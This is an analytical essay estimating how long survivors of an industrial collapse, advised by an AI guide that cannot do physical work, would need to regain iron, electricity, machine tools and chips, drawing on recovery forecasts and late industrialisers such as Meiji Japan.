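# How long an advanced AI would need to rebuild industrial technology through low-tech human groups

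## The question and what the answer depends on

Industrial technology depends on a few abilities: smelting metal in bulk, turning fuel, wind or water into power, cutting metal precisely and, since the mid-twentieth century, making electronic circuits. A society that lost its mines, factories and power stations in a war, pandemic or other catastrophe would have to regain these abilities before it could make most of what people in rich countries now use. How many years would that take if an advanced AI advised and coordinated the survivors but gave them no tools, fuel or materials? Nobody seems to have published an estimate of exactly this, though two related debates come close.

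One relevant line of research is on recovery from catastrophe. Luisa Rodriguez asked whether the survivors of a collapse would industrialise again and how soon, in a draft she wrote in 2019–20. She later posted it with a warning that parts of it were probably wrong. For the physical side of rebuilding, she relied on Lewis Dartnell, who supervised the work, and on his book *The Knowledge* (2014), a manual for starting again that runs from crop rotation and soap to acids, glass and electricity. Dartnell allows for a grace period in which people live off what the old society left behind, and then explains how they could make things for themselves. But readers can't ask a book follow-up questions, such as why their kiln cracked.

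The other debate concerns how long AI systems will depend on human labor. In *Self-sufficient AI*, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra (2026) defined a population of AI systems that could keep copying itself if every human died, because it ran its own mines, chip plants, power supply and robots. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee debate when AI might reach that point and discuss a halfway stage in which an AI without good enough robots could direct people who wear cameras and earpieces. They disagree widely about how many people it would need. This arrangement is nearly the one considered here, except that their workers would still have a world of working machinery to draw on.

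### The scenario

Suppose the survivors or their descendants live in low-tech groups, which farm or forage with hand tools and, at most, animal power. Suppose too that the climate still lets crops grow. Rodriguez became less sure of this after writing her draft, because extreme warming could hold farming back for millennia.

This report calls the AI the guide. It sees through cameras, listens, and talks to people in their own language. It knows what the earlier civilisation wrote down and can use that knowledge to work out methods that nobody recorded. It plans work, teaches, keeps accounts and coordinates groups that live far apart. It cannot do physical work, and at first it does not know local facts, such as which hill holds ore or which clay cracks in the fire. People have to explore, dig and test before it can advise them on those.

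Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, describe much the same role for an AI in the present economy. Workers wear sensors, and the AI advises each of them in real time and continually adjusts the plans of whole factories. They roughly guess that physical output would rise about tenfold, with a doubling from more productive workers, a tripling from better-run organisations and another doubling from people leaving desk jobs for manual ones. Little of this applies to a farming village, which has hardly any desk workers to redeploy and no factories to run better.

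The scenario optimistically assumes that the guide's computers and power supply keep working, which is doubtful over decades, and that people follow its advice. Lee, who writes about technology, hopes that humans would refuse to live under such direction.

### Three starting points

What lies around the survivors matters as much as what the guide knows.

With **no usable ruins**, the old metal has rusted away or lies out of reach, and people must make everything from what they can grow, cut or dig. Their path would differ from history because earlier miners have taken much of the fuel that was easiest to reach and most of the sulphur in accessible volcanic deposits. Survivors would have to get sulphur by heating pyrite, as Rodriguez notes. She is less worried about coal. The largest coal mine in the world, North Antelope Rochelle in the United States, is a surface mine that produced about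 100 million tons in 2018, twice what Britain produced in 1850. That coal would help a group living nearby, but a group on another continent would need ships to reach it.

With **ruins open to salvage**, people can recover materials, machines and chips. Rodriguez estimates that some iron and steel objects could last for thousands of years and reinforced concrete for several hundred. Melting scrap is far easier than smelting ore. Salvage also supplies finished parts. During the Bosnian War, civilians built floating generators from car alternators without needing to know how to draw copper wire or make a bearing. But the stock is finite, and people take the best pieces first.

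With **surviving pockets of skill and machinery**, a few places still have a running workshop or power plant and people who know how to operate it. Survivors there have to maintain the equipment, train successors and build copies for other places before the last machines wear out. The guide has much less to teach, since a machinist can show an apprentice how to do the work.

### When a technology counts as recovered

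Rodriguez's best-case estimate for recovery is 100 to 3,700 years. Readers of her draft asked whether recovery meant passing today's level of technology, building a stable society with advancing technology, or regaining today's income per head. One reader inferred that she meant something like the world of 1945, when humans first had weapons that might threaten their own survival. These milestones may be generations apart, so nobody can judge whether a forecast is right without knowing which one it refers to.

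Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, use a looser standard, under which recovery need not reproduce today's institutions or technologies as long as enough capacity for a viable human future survives or can return. That is reasonable for deciding whether a catastrophe is permanent, but it is too vague for a forecaster to date. The four milestones below are narrower. Each has a test that people who disagree about the forecast could check, and each depends on whether a region can *make* something, not just use it. Another of Rodriguez's readers drew the same distinction, expecting survivors to be using computers again very soon after a collapse but not extending that expectation to making them.

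| Milestone | Test, for a region of 100,000 people | What falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Bulk iron and steel | The region smelts 1,000 tonnes a year from ore, five years running | Melting down scrap |
| Electricity and engines | Generators and engines built in the region deliver 1,000 kilowatt-hours per person per year | Running salvaged generators |
| Machine tools | A lathe built in the region cuts the precision parts of a second lathe that is at least as accurate, and the second does the same for a third | Repairing salvaged lathes |
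| Integrated circuits | The region makes 1,000 working chips a year, each with a few thousand transistors, from silicon it has refined itself | Reusing old chips |

The thresholds are conventions, and they are modest. A thousand tonnes of iron and steel is 10 kilograms per person, or 50 for a household of five, which would be enough for axes and ploughshares, with some left for machinery. A thousand kilowatt-hours is a fortieth of the energy that supports the average European for a year, which Rodriguez puts at about 40,000 (she gives 90,000 for the average American). Reaching the thresholds would still take a lot of building. Rodriguez reports that researchers who fitted a generator to a traditional windmill got a little over 50,000 kilowatt-hours a year from it, so the region would need about 2,000 such mills, or the equivalent in water turbines and steam engines.

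The lathe matters because people use it to cut the round and threaded parts of other machines. Its accuracy depends on a long threaded rod called the lead screw. The chips in the last test are roughly equivalent to the first microprocessors of the early 1970s, which were far less powerful than the hardware an advanced AI runs on. Making them would still require every step that Cotra lists for her self-sufficient AI: mining pure quartz, making wafers from it, and etching circuits into the wafers.

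### What knowledge can replace

In a familiar thought experiment, a person from 2020 is sent back to the year 1200 and tries to rebuild the technology she knows. She could rebuild very little, even if she is an expert. A bicycle builder, for example, knows how to put a bicycle together from steel tube, chain, ball bearings and tyres, but she has always bought these parts and has never seen the machines that make them. With a willing blacksmith and a carpenter, she could probably demonstrate the idea in wood and iron, but the result might not be good enough for anyone to pay to ride it.

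Sending the whole population of 2020 back with her would help less than one might expect. Its engineers know how to make modern goods with modern equipment, but they mostly do not know how to get from a medieval forge to that equipment, because each generation teaches the methods that suit its own tools and lets the older ones lapse. Much of what humanity has accumulated is in the tools themselves. The travellers would also arrive poor, so many of the engineers would have to work as farmers.

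A guide removes the first part of this handicap. It knows every trade, and it can reconstruct the abandoned steps between the forge and the factory from old handbooks, archaeology and physics. The group still lacks tools and is still poor. Real cases of transplanted expertise follow a similar pattern. When Hernán Cortés besieged Tenochtitlan in 1521, he used a fleet that Tlaxcalan workers had built under the direction of one Spanish shipwright, Martín López. López supplied the know-how, but the crucial fittings came from the ships in which the Spaniards had sailed to Mexico.

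### Discovery time and accumulation time

The history of any technology mixes two kinds of delay. Discovery time is the time people spent finding out what works. Accumulation time is the time they spent growing food, digging mines, building factories and equipment, training workers and increasing in number, which they would have had to do even with perfect instructions.

Take a technology that needed 150 years to develop, and assume that 80% of this was discovery. The 80% is not a measurement; it is there only to show the method. Discovery then accounts for 120 years and accumulation for 30. If a guide makes discovery *s* times faster and leaves accumulation alone, the new total is

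30 + 120/*s* years.

A guide that speeds up discovery fourfold cuts the total to 60 years, and a tenfold speed-up cuts it to 42. A perfect guide, which reduces discovery time to zero, still leaves 30 years. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. The whole job can't take less time than the part that nobody can speed up. The result depends heavily on how much of the original 150 years is assumed to be discovery. If discovery were only half, a perfect guide would leave 75 years, and if it were 95%, 7.5 years.

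The time spent on discovery and the time spent on accumulation overlapped. While inventors were still struggling with the steam engine, other people were digging mines, clearing land and raising children. If accumulation really took 90 years, most of them alongside discovery, then removing discovery would still leave 90 years, not the 30 that simple subtraction gave. Subtraction could also overestimate the time needed, because people who don't know where they are heading build a lot that turns out to be useless, and a group with a guide could skip it.

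The discovery share was plainly high for some items. Rodriguez reports that the first precise metal screw thread took 200 to 300 years of gradual improvement, whereas survivors who found one good lead screw in the ruins could use it to cut many more. One of her readers argued that inventing, not building, held people back across industry as a whole, but he offered this as an intuition, without data. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, however, raises doubts about whether a shortage of very capable workers is the main obstacle to rapid technological progress in the present economy. If other obstacles slow progress in a world that already has factories, they would presumably slow it more in a world that has none.

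Some knowledge does not fit neatly on either side of the division. Tacit knowledge is skill that people have but cannot fully put into words, and they usually learn it by practising beside someone who already has it. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, restarting the plants might well take decades, because thousands of workers would have taken with them their knowledge of which settings stop which fault on which machine. Cotra replies that developers will by then have trained AI systems on that knowledge, because doing so is profitable, and that a capable enough AI could work out the rest by trial and error. Both replies concern what the AI knows, but people also need practice. A novice smelter with perfect instructions would still ruin some iron before she became skilled, and those months or years count as accumulation.

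How long the accumulation takes depends on two more factors. One is closure, the share of its own parts and inputs that a production system can make. No single machine comes near full closure, and Davidson and Hadshar expect the same of future robots. They think an individual robot probably could not copy itself, though a set of factories might jointly make every part the set contains. Even a workshop that makes 95% of a lathe by weight must stop making lathes when it runs out of bearings salvaged from the ruins. Geography also limits closure. Natural rubber comes from a few places in the tropics, so a northern region would have to trade for it or develop the extensive chemistry needed to make synthetic rubber.

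The critical path is the longest chain of steps that must follow one another, and it sets the shortest possible total time however many people are at work. Rodriguez describes, for example, how survivors could build a crude kiln from bricks fired over wood, use it to fire better bricks, build a stronger kiln from those, and so on. If each kiln takes a season to build, dry and fire, the third cannot be ready before the end of the third season, and extra workers would only produce more bricks. A guide can shorten such a chain by leaving out steps that people once took and later found unnecessary, and by having miners trained and ore stacked before the furnace is ready, but it cannot make clay dry faster or children grow up sooner.

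## Estimates of recovery time drawn from long-run history

Nobody has watched an industrial civilisation collapse and recover, so people estimate how long survivors would need to rebuild industry without a guide from how long humans took to develop it the first time. They then consider what would go faster or slower on a second attempt. Their estimates range from ten to 33,000 years.

### A random wait, shortened by what survives

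Rodriguez considers survivors who have lost farming as well as industry and live by hunting and gathering. She expects farming to return within years if the climate allows, since people in several regions took it up independently after the last glacial period ended about 11,700 years ago. She is less sure about the step from farming to industry, which has happened only once. Her best guess is that the right conditions would take 10,000 years to arise on average, though she admits that a single case is very weak evidence for an average.

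To put a range around this figure she uses an exponential distribution, the standard model for events that strike at random, such as the decay of a radioactive atom. If the average wait is *m* years, the chance that industry has arrived by year *t* is

1 − e^(−*t*/*m*).

If the average time to industrialise, *m*, is 10,000 years, her 90% interval runs from about 500 to 30,000 years. Industry arrives earlier than that in 5% of imaginary reruns of history and later in another 5%. She says half of all reruns would have industrialised in such a world, but an average of 10,000 years implies 63% by year 10,000. This discrepancy is small compared with the other uncertainties.

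An exponential model of the wait for industry assumes that the chance of industrializing stays constant over time. A society that has farmed for 5,000 years would therefore have the same expected wait as one that planted its first crop yesterday, and nothing people built in the meantime would shorten it.

In a pessimistic case, Rodriguez assumes that the British were unusually lucky and that only one rerun of history in ten would have industrialised as early as they did. The average wait then rises to about 90,000 years, with a 90% interval of 4,400 to 280,000 years.

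Survivors would have advantages over the first farmers, and a few handicaps. Rodriguez gives each a multiplier, where 2 means recovery goes twice as fast.

| What differs the second time | Multiplier | Her reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Resources and salvage | 0.5 to 1.5 | Ruins supply materials and examples, but earlier miners took the easiest ores and fuels |
| Knowledge | 1.1 to 2 | About 80,000 libraries are in countries that have very dry regions and would probably stay out of a nuclear war |
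| Population | 1.1 to 3 | Clean water, soap and rehydration salts keep more people alive |
| Institutions and values | 5 to 10 | Property rights, law and the scientific method may outlast the collapse |
| Attitudes to technology | 0.9 to 1 | Some survivors may shun technology for a while |

Multiplying the low ends of the multipliers gives 2.7, and multiplying the high ends gives 90. Rodriguez rounds this range to "3–90X". Dividing 10,000 years by 2.7 and by 90 produces her best-case range of 100 to 3,700 years, and dividing 90,000 years by the same numbers produces her pessimistic range of 1,000 to 33,000 years. In a footnote she writes that she added the multipliers to get 3 to 90, but the low ends add up to 8.6 and the high ends to 17.5, so she must have multiplied them.

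Her final ranges are narrower than her assumptions imply because she divides the average wait but ignores the spread around it. If we also divide the ends of the 500-to-30,000-year interval, the best case ranges from 6 to 11,000 years. Nobody could build an industrial economy from nothing in six years. The figure is that low only because the formula leaves out the time needed for building.

Most of the reduction in Rodriguez's estimated recovery time comes from her multiplier for institutions and values, which she calls very speculative. Setting it to 1 changes her best case to between 1,100 and 18,000 years. She defends the multiplier's size by asking how much faster people would have got through the Middle Ages if they had understood the scientific method, though that is arguably a point about knowledge. Her multiplier for knowledge is at most 2, even though she thinks a lack of ideas has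 historically limited growth more than a lack of resources or equipment.

This precision was enough for her to judge whether an asteroid, a supervolcano or some other natural disaster would wipe people out before they rebuilt. Taking the annual risk of such an extinction as 1 in 870,000, she puts the chance of recovery between 97% and 99.99%. A few extra centuries hardly change that estimate, but they matter a great deal to someone asking whether survivors would have engines again within two generations. Her warning about errors in the draft also covers these conclusions, and by the time she posted it she thought permanent stagnation somewhat more likely than when she wrote it.

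### Whether industry would return at all

Any average wait assumes that industry would eventually return. In *Civilization Re-Emerging After a Catastrophic Collapse*, the forum writer MichaelA (2020) summarises a 2019 talk in which the philosopher Karim Jebari questioned this assumption. Jebari argued that many societies developed farming independently, but only one developed mass production. China and Bengal had most of the supposed ingredients for industrialisation, including capital-intensive manufacturing, but did not industrialise. He concluded that the industrial revolution was more of a "lucky shot" than people tend to assume, and that survivors could expect to regain farming but had much less reason to expect industry.

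MichaelA offers a counterargument that he calls very speculative. Farming spread slowly enough for people elsewhere to invent it independently, whereas industry reached other societies within decades, before anyone could invent it again. Rodriguez makes much the same point. If they are right, the fact that industry arose only once tells us little about how likely it was. Another participant in the discussion points out that humans lived for hundreds of thousands of years without farming, then industrialised about 10,000 years after adopting it, which suggests that farming was the harder step. But far more people were alive in those 10,000 years than in most earlier periods of that length, so there were more people who might have invented something.

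Historians have also looked for earlier societies that came close to industrializing, and Rodriguez describes two. Between the first century BCE and the first century CE, the Roman Empire had a fast-growing population, rising coal production, busy trade and a concept of property rights. China under the Northern Song dynasty (960–1127) had blast furnaces, movable-type printing and water-powered textile machinery. The number of registered households rose from 6.2 million in 980 to 17.5 million in 1101, and cast-iron output rose sharply. Growth stalled in the thirteenth century, when the Song dynasty fell.

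Whether these societies were close to industry depends on what made the difference in Britain, and Rodriguez sorts the explanations into three groups:

- **Markets.** A growing population with money to spend on goods was enough. Rome and Song China were then ready, and their failure to industrialise was bad luck.
- **Resources.** Industry also needed the abundant raw materials that an empire could extract from its colonies.
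- **Institutions and culture.** Industry needed markets and resources, and on top of them laws and habits of mind that rewarded invention.

One version of the institutional explanation begins with the Black Death, which killed between 23% and 60% of Europeans. In this account, the survivors earned more, and high wages and cheap coal made it worthwhile to invent labour-saving machines. Each step is open to dispute. The economic historian Gregory Clark found that these gains disappeared within a century. Carl Benedikt Frey objects that the plague also struck other European countries, none of which industrialised first. He credits a British government that sided with factory owners against the workers their machines displaced.

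These disagreements affect how much a guide could do, because it could supply the inventions and much of the scientific method but not a colony, a coal seam or a million customers. If high wages and cheap fuel were what made early machines profitable, then in a poor village with low wages and expensive fuel, a steam pump would cost more to run than a team of people with buckets. The villagers would have to build the pump at a loss, trusting the guide that it would lead to better machines, and they could do so only if their farms produced surplus food.

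David Manheim, replying to MichaelA, argued that earlier societies mainly lacked the awareness that progress in a given area was possible. Survivors would have that awareness unless they lost almost all knowledge. He added that most people he has talked to about collapse agree, but cautioned that he has had few such conversations. His point weakens Jebari's argument even for survivors without a guide. Survivors with a guide would know both that steam engines are possible and how to build them.

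### Timing the stages one by one

In *How long until recovery after collapse?*, Jehn (2024), who writes a running review of research on societal collapse, divides the move from foraging to industry into three stages and asks how long each usually took. He does not treat recovery as a random wait.

| Stage | Time | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging to early farming | 500 to 2,000 years | Radiocarbon dates and the archaeology of the Near East |
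| Early farming to a complex state such as medieval England | About 2,500 years | 23 regional histories |
| Complex state to today's richest countries | About 500 years | The share of workers in farming since 1300 |

Jehn combines typical times for each stage, taken from different places and periods, into a total of about 5,000 years, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500. No single society followed this path from start to finish. He assumes favourable conditions throughout, including a stable, warm climate.

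The evidence for the earliest stage is indirect. Riris and colleagues (2024) combined radiocarbon data from 16 studies to trace population size over the past 30,000 years. Larger populations leave more datable material, so a dip in the number of dates suggests a dip in population. Most of these dips lasted 100 to 500 years, and the longest lasted 2,000. Jehn uses them as a stand-in for the time people need to reach a more organised way of life, but a population can shrink and regrow without changing how it lives. He also cites a review by Melinda Zeder (2011), who found that people in the Near East took around 2,000 years to get from early attempts at farming to established agriculture. Survivors with modern seed would not have to domesticate wild plants as those people did, and low-tech groups that already farm could skip the stage altogether.

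Jehn draws on Wand and Hoyer (2024) for the long middle stage. They used Seshat, a large database of historical societies, to track a combined measure of social complexity in 23 regions over time, including the size of a state and its layers of administration. In each region complexity tended to rise slowly, then quickly, and then level off, with a typical growth period of about 2,500 years. When a reader of the forum copy of *How long until recovery after collapse* asked whether this stage might be a serious bottleneck, Jehn replied that he expected it to "just take time", since civilisations as separate as Egypt, China and the Incas had all gone through it.

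That regularity is evidence against Rodriguez's assumption that nothing accumulates. If complexity depended on one lucky event with an exponentially distributed waiting time, some regions would have waited many times longer than others. The similar growth periods suggest a process that takes roughly the same time wherever it starts, perhaps because populations must grow and each generation has to build on the work of the last. The process may also have been slow because people had to invent things that a guide could teach, such as writing and accounting. The data do not show how much each of these explanations contributed. They also describe the growth of states, and a region of 100,000 people might reach the early milestones without becoming anything like medieval England.

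Jehn found no studies of the final stage, so he estimated its length from a chart of the share of workers in farming. That share was roughly 50 to 80% in pre-industrial societies. It began to fall around 1500, slowly for 300 years and then fast for 200. This is the weakest of his three measurements, because the share of farm workers shows that an economy changed but not what held it back. It also matters most here, since a farming group with iron tools and draught animals would already be near the start of this stage. The 500 years end at the level of today's richest countries, which is beyond all four milestones.

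Jehn's 5,000-year estimate assumes that recovery happens, which he doubts. Modern humans existed for around 200,000 years before any of them built a civilisation, so he thinks that first step was unlikely, and the last step, industrialisation, has arguably happened only once. He expects survivors to regain pre-industrial levels within a few thousand years but considers anything beyond that quite uncertain. He is somewhat hopeful because people often failed to invent things they already had the means to make. Europeans, for example, could have built wheelbarrows long before they did.

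His total is longer than most of Rodriguez's best-case range, mainly because he doesn't count any help survivors would get from books, ruins or surviving institutions. Without her multipliers, her average would be twice as long as his total.

### Shorter guesses

Several of Rodriguez's readers thought her far too pessimistic. One expected survivors to rebuild industrial society in less than a thousand years, even starting as hunter-gatherers, and gave an argument for about 200. He allows at most a century to reach something like ancient Athens, a farming society rich enough for some people to study and experiment. He expects industrialization to take another century, because the survivors would have machines from the old world to examine and diagrams to copy. He thinks rulers would fund the work if they expected to have cannons in 50 years and bombers in 100.

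He admits that the hard part of the first century is reproducing the Athenian appetite for discovery, which most ancient cities lacked, and he counts on memories of the old world to supply it. The second century rests on his view that invention took up most of the time in the original history. He doesn't estimate how long it would take to open the mines, build the furnaces or train the workers, which is what matters here, so the 100 years is a guess. Unlike the historical estimates, though, it concerns people who know what they are trying to build.

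Another reader expected that after most collapses, survivors would be "well into the 20th century" technologically within ten years. He thought his father, a keen gardener in Chicago, could grow a thousand times his own needs within five years if he had nearby farmland, tractors, fuel, a well and some books. Because this example depends on salvaged machines and fuel, it shows how quickly people might live well among the ruins but not how soon they could make their own tractors. A third reader called the ten-year figure incredibly optimistic because earlier generations had already used up so many of the easily obtained resources.

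One objection is that more expensive fuel and minerals might prevent industrialization, not just delay it. If they slowed growth so much that output never rose faster than population, each gain would go into feeding more people, and everyone would stay poor. Rodriguez worries about a related trap, in which farmers close to starvation refuse to risk a harvest on an untested method. An AI guide could tell them which methods had worked elsewhere, but a farmer with one field would still risk her harvest because those methods might not suit her soil.

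### A poll and a simulation

*Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) reports estimates of how much a global loss of industry would reduce humanity's long-term potential, not how long recovery would take. One estimate comes from a poll at a 2018 conference on effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. The poll was taken after a presentation, and many in the audience knew the field of existential risk. The average answer was 16%. Sandberg's own inputs to a second version of the paper's model averaged 7%.

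Respondents chose between broad bands, the highest of which ran from 10% to 100%. Denkenberger and colleagues recorded every answer in that band as 30%. Half the audience chose it, contributing about 15 percentage points to the 16% average, so the average depends heavily on the value assigned to that band. It also cannot be converted into a recovery time. An answer of 16% could mean a 16% chance of never recovering, or a certain recovery followed by a worse future. The poll does suggest that many people who had thought about the matter did not take recovery for granted.

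In *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026) give recovery times of between 0 and 100 years. They simulated ten possible futures for Earth over 1,000 years to estimate how often a distant observer would find a civilisation active. In each simulated year, a society gains some technology and uses up some resources. When the resources run out or a random disaster strikes, it loses part of its technology and lies dormant for a set number of years, then regains some of its resources and starts again.

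Blanco and colleagues assumed the length of the dormant period, choosing it to suit the type of government in each future. For instance, they chose 40 to 60 years under a single ruler because they reasoned that central control speeds up reorganisation. They state that these values are "not based on empirical observation", so their results cannot support a forecast of recovery time.

A society can come out of its dormant period without regaining what it lost. In the scenario with the longest delay, a society of small farming communities lies dormant for 100 years and restarts with a tenth of its original resources. It uses these up in 24 years and collapses again before getting back to its earlier level of technology. When Blanco and colleagues varied the delay from 5 to 100 years, the share of time that a civilisation was active usually changed only gradually. The rate at which it used resources,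 and the fraction of them it recovered after a collapse, made more difference.

Blanco and colleagues are more useful on how to shorten the delay. They argue that stores of essential knowledge would help survivors, but that people who found one might not recognise it or might need a long time to work out what it meant. Reading how to do something is also different from being able to do it. Survivors would not have to decipher a guide that spoke their language, and it could correct their mistakes as they practised. Blanco and colleagues do not estimate how much time this would save.

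### What changes with a guide

The simplest way to account for a guide in Rodriguez's calculation is to raise the knowledge multiplier and leave everything else unchanged. The values of 5, 10 and 100 below are illustrative, since nobody has measured this multiplier.

| Knowledge multiplier | Best case (average wait 10,000 years) | Pessimistic case (average wait 90,000 years) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 to 2, her own range | 110 to 3,700 years | 1,000 to 33,000 years |
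| 5 | 44 to 810 years | 400 to 7,300 years |
| 10 | 22 to 400 years | 200 to 3,600 years |
| 100 | 2 to 40 years | 20 to 360 years |

Even a tenfold multiplier leaves up to 3,600 years in the pessimistic case. But that multiplier understates what a guide would do, for two reasons. First, knowledge affects the other multipliers. A guide that teaches hygiene keeps more children alive, and one that keeps honest accounts and settles which of two methods works better does some of the work of institutions. Second, a guide would stop skills from dying out, because it would remember them and could teach them again. Rodriguez describes how people in the Torres Islands of Vanuatu lost the ability to build seaworthy canoes, and how builders went without Roman concrete until 1824 although the Pantheon was still standing. Small populations are especially likely to lose skills, because most pupils end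 up slightly worse than their teacher and a small group has few exceptional pupils to make up for it.

The other, more fundamental reason is that Rodriguez's 10,000 years is a wait for a rare combination of circumstances to arise by chance. A group that has instructions for a blast furnace does not need that accident, so most of the wait disappears. Dividing the wait by ten assumes that the group still needs the accident and that the guide only makes it ten times more likely each year. The best case and the pessimistic one differ only in how lucky they assume the British were, so most of the difference between them disappears too. How much remains depends on whether Britain's luck lay in its ideas or in its coal, colonies and customers.

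The same feature makes the two-year estimate in the bottom row of the table absurd, since two years is too short to train a competent smith, let alone build an industry. The formula counts only waiting time, so a large enough multiplier can shrink the estimate to almost nothing. Because it leaves out the time people need to farm, dig, build and learn, no choice of multipliers can show how long a guided recovery would take.

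Jehn's figures include time for both accumulation and discovery, in unknown proportions. If a farming group starts near the beginning of his final stage, 500 years is a reasonable first estimate for recovery without a guide, and a guide should shorten it. The group might still need more than 500 years if it is small or far from ore and fuel, because Europe in 1500 had tens of millions of people and traded across several continents.

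One of Rodriguez's readers suggested that poor countries that caught up after others had industrialised are a better comparison than a rerun of history. Their people knew what they were aiming for and could often learn from someone who had done it before. Jehn notes that China cut the share of its workers in farming from about 80% to 25% in 50 years, but he sets the case aside because survivors of a global collapse would have no industrial countries to learn from. An AI guide would give survivors the knowledge that China drew on, but not the machines.

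## Countries that industrialised with foreign experts and machines

Countries that industrialised late could send planners to working steelworks abroad and hire the people who ran them. But they also bought machines, borrowed money and sold goods to richer countries, which survivors could not do. Their history is useful here only if we can separate the effect of the foreign experts' advice from the effects of the countries' other advantages.

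The table covers four of these countries. Japan's starting point is the Meiji Restoration of 1868, when a new government replaced the shogun's and set out to copy Western industry. For each of the other three, the starting point is the beginning of its first five-year plan.

| Start | Bulk iron and steel | Electricity | Machine tools | Integrated circuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 1868 | 33 to 36 years (Yawata works, 1901–04) | About 50 (electricity displaces steam in industry, 1910s) | 21 to the first lathes (1889), over 77 to independence in machinery | About 93 (early 1960s) |
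| Soviet Union, 1928 | Had it already; 4 to the new works at Magnitogorsk (1932) | 4 to the Dnieper dam (1932), about 40 to nearly all villages | Made some already | About 34 (early 1960s) |
| South Korea, 1962 | 11 (Pohang works, 1973) | About 17 (nearly all villages, late 1970s) | About 15 (1970s) | 12 to 21 (simple chips mid-1970s, advanced memory chips 1983) |
| China, 1953 | Had it already; 5 to the new works at Wuhan (1958) | About 40 (nearly all villages, 1990s) | About 2 (mid-1950s) | About 12 (1965) |

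Most of these dates are widely cited landmarks rather than the results of one study using a consistent test, and some could be off by several years. They mostly mark when something first worked, which can be decades before a country makes much of it. Readers can learn little about Japan or the Soviet Union from the chip column, because American engineers did not invent the integrated circuit until 1958–59.

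None of the four countries started as a low-tech group. The Soviet Union had thousands of factories and millions of farms in 1928, according to *The Soviet economy* (2018). China took over an ironworks at Anshan that a Japanese railway company was running by 1920. Japan is the most useful case because it started with the least modern industry, but it also had about 35 million people, a national market and skilled metalworkers.

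### What Japan paid for advice

An official who bought equipment abroad for the government of Japan's last shogun recommended bringing back a foreign instructor, or "live machine", with every machine. *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution* (Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein, 2025) reports that the Japanese government later hired 2,400 foreigners, who provided 9,506 person-years of training, or about four years each. More than half of that time went to schools and colleges and to the ministries building railways, telegraphs and water supplies. *Exploring Japanese History* gives a total of about 3,000 foreign specialists, with more than 500 in the country in 1876.

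Japan's foreign experts were expensive. Their pay came to about 2% of all government spending in 1876, and in 1879 it equalled two-thirds of the public works budget. Thomas Kinder, a British engineer at the mint, earned 1,045 yen a month when one of the highest officials in the country earned 800.

This was very little advice per person, though. At the same ratio, a region of 100,000 people would receive about 27 person-years of advice in total. A guide that could talk to a hundred people at once would provide that in about three months. However, it could not take a tool out of a pupil's hand and show her how to hold it, and much of the purpose of a working machine was to allow that kind of hands-on teaching.

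Language was a separate obstacle. In 1870, 84% of the world's technical books were in English, French, German or Italian, and Japanese had no words for much of what these books described. Ishikawa Masatatsu, who set up Japan's first cotton-spinning mill, could not read the English book on spinning that his lord showed him. Translators spent a year turning it into Dutch, which he could read, and the mill did not open until 11 years after the lord hired him. The government responded to the language problem by compiling dictionaries and paying translators. Japanese translators had produced 8 translations of Western technical books between 1500 and 1860, and the total reached 608 by 1900.

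A guide that spoke the survivors' language would make all of that work unnecessary, but pupils would still need years to learn, and food while they did. Japan made elementary school compulsory in 1872, but many parents resisted, and it took until 1890 to enrol 91% of boys and 72% of girls. Education took 11% of the national budget in 1880. The government could afford this because it had reformed the land tax in 1873, and by 1884 it was collecting eight times as much tax per person as China. In a farming country, a land tax draws on the farm surplus, and survivors would need some equivalent to support their pupils.

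### Kamaishi

The ironworks at Kamaishi, on Japan's north-east coast, show how expert advice can fail. People in the district were already making iron when the government arrived. Oshima Takato, a samurai who had helped translate a Dutch book on casting cannon, started a blast furnace there in January 1858. The Saga domain had used the same book for its furnaces. A blast furnace is a tall shaft in which burning fuel and a stream of air turn ore into liquid pig iron. Oshima's furnace burned charcoal, and a water wheel supplied the power.

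Iida (1980), in *Origin and development of iron and steel technology in Japan*, reports that by 1868 the district had about ten such furnaces, making about 3,000 tons a year in total. One furnace at nearby Hashino ran from 1858 to 1894, according to The Japan Journal's *Sites of the Meiji Industrial Revolution*. The first milestone is for a region of 100,000 people to produce a third of what the ten furnaces made. A group with ore, forest, a river and good instructions might therefore reach it without imported machinery.

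In 1874 the new government decided to build a much bigger ironworks. Oshima proposed five furnaces, each making 5 to 6 tons a day, with horses to pull the ore wagons. A German engineer named Bianchie proposed two furnaces of 25 tons a day and a steam railway. The ministry chose Bianchie's plan and sent Oshima to a mine elsewhere. It then imported the furnaces, locomotives and rails from Britain, with British engineers and foremen to run them.

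The works opened in September 1880. After 97 days, a fire in the charcoal shop and a shortage of charcoal stopped the furnace for more than a year. It restarted in February 1882, but the operators ran short of charcoal again and switched to coke, which is coal baked to drive off its gases. The coke was poor and did not suit the ore, and the outlet for the molten iron became blocked. The furnace stopped in September after another 196 days, and the government closed the works in December.

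Historians disagree about the underlying cause. Iida blames the mining and transport of ore, which still depended on hand labour and could not keep a large furnace supplied. *The Growth of Iron & Steel Industry in Japan* says the attempt to use coke failed because its properties had not been studied beforehand. *Background of the technology transfer failure at Kamaishi iron mill* (2002) also points to a lack of demand for iron. Hayashi (1990), in *Transfer and Self-Reliance in Iron and Steel Technology*, doubts that charcoal was scarce, because the area was famous for it, and suspects that the works could not get it to the furnace. These explanations are compatible. A furnace five times as large as the local ones needed five times the supplies each day, from suppliers who had never worked on that scale.

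A merchant, Tanaka Chobei, bought what was left. His men had almost no experience of making iron, and by Hayashi's account they succeeded only on the forty-eighth attempt. They succeeded by returning to a small furnace of Oshima's type, near a good supply of firewood, and using ore that the previous managers had rejected. *Background of the technology transfer failure at Kamaishi iron mill* records that the furnace began to run continuously in October 1886. In 1890 an army arsenal tested the iron, found it as good as a well-known Italian brand, and became a regular customer.

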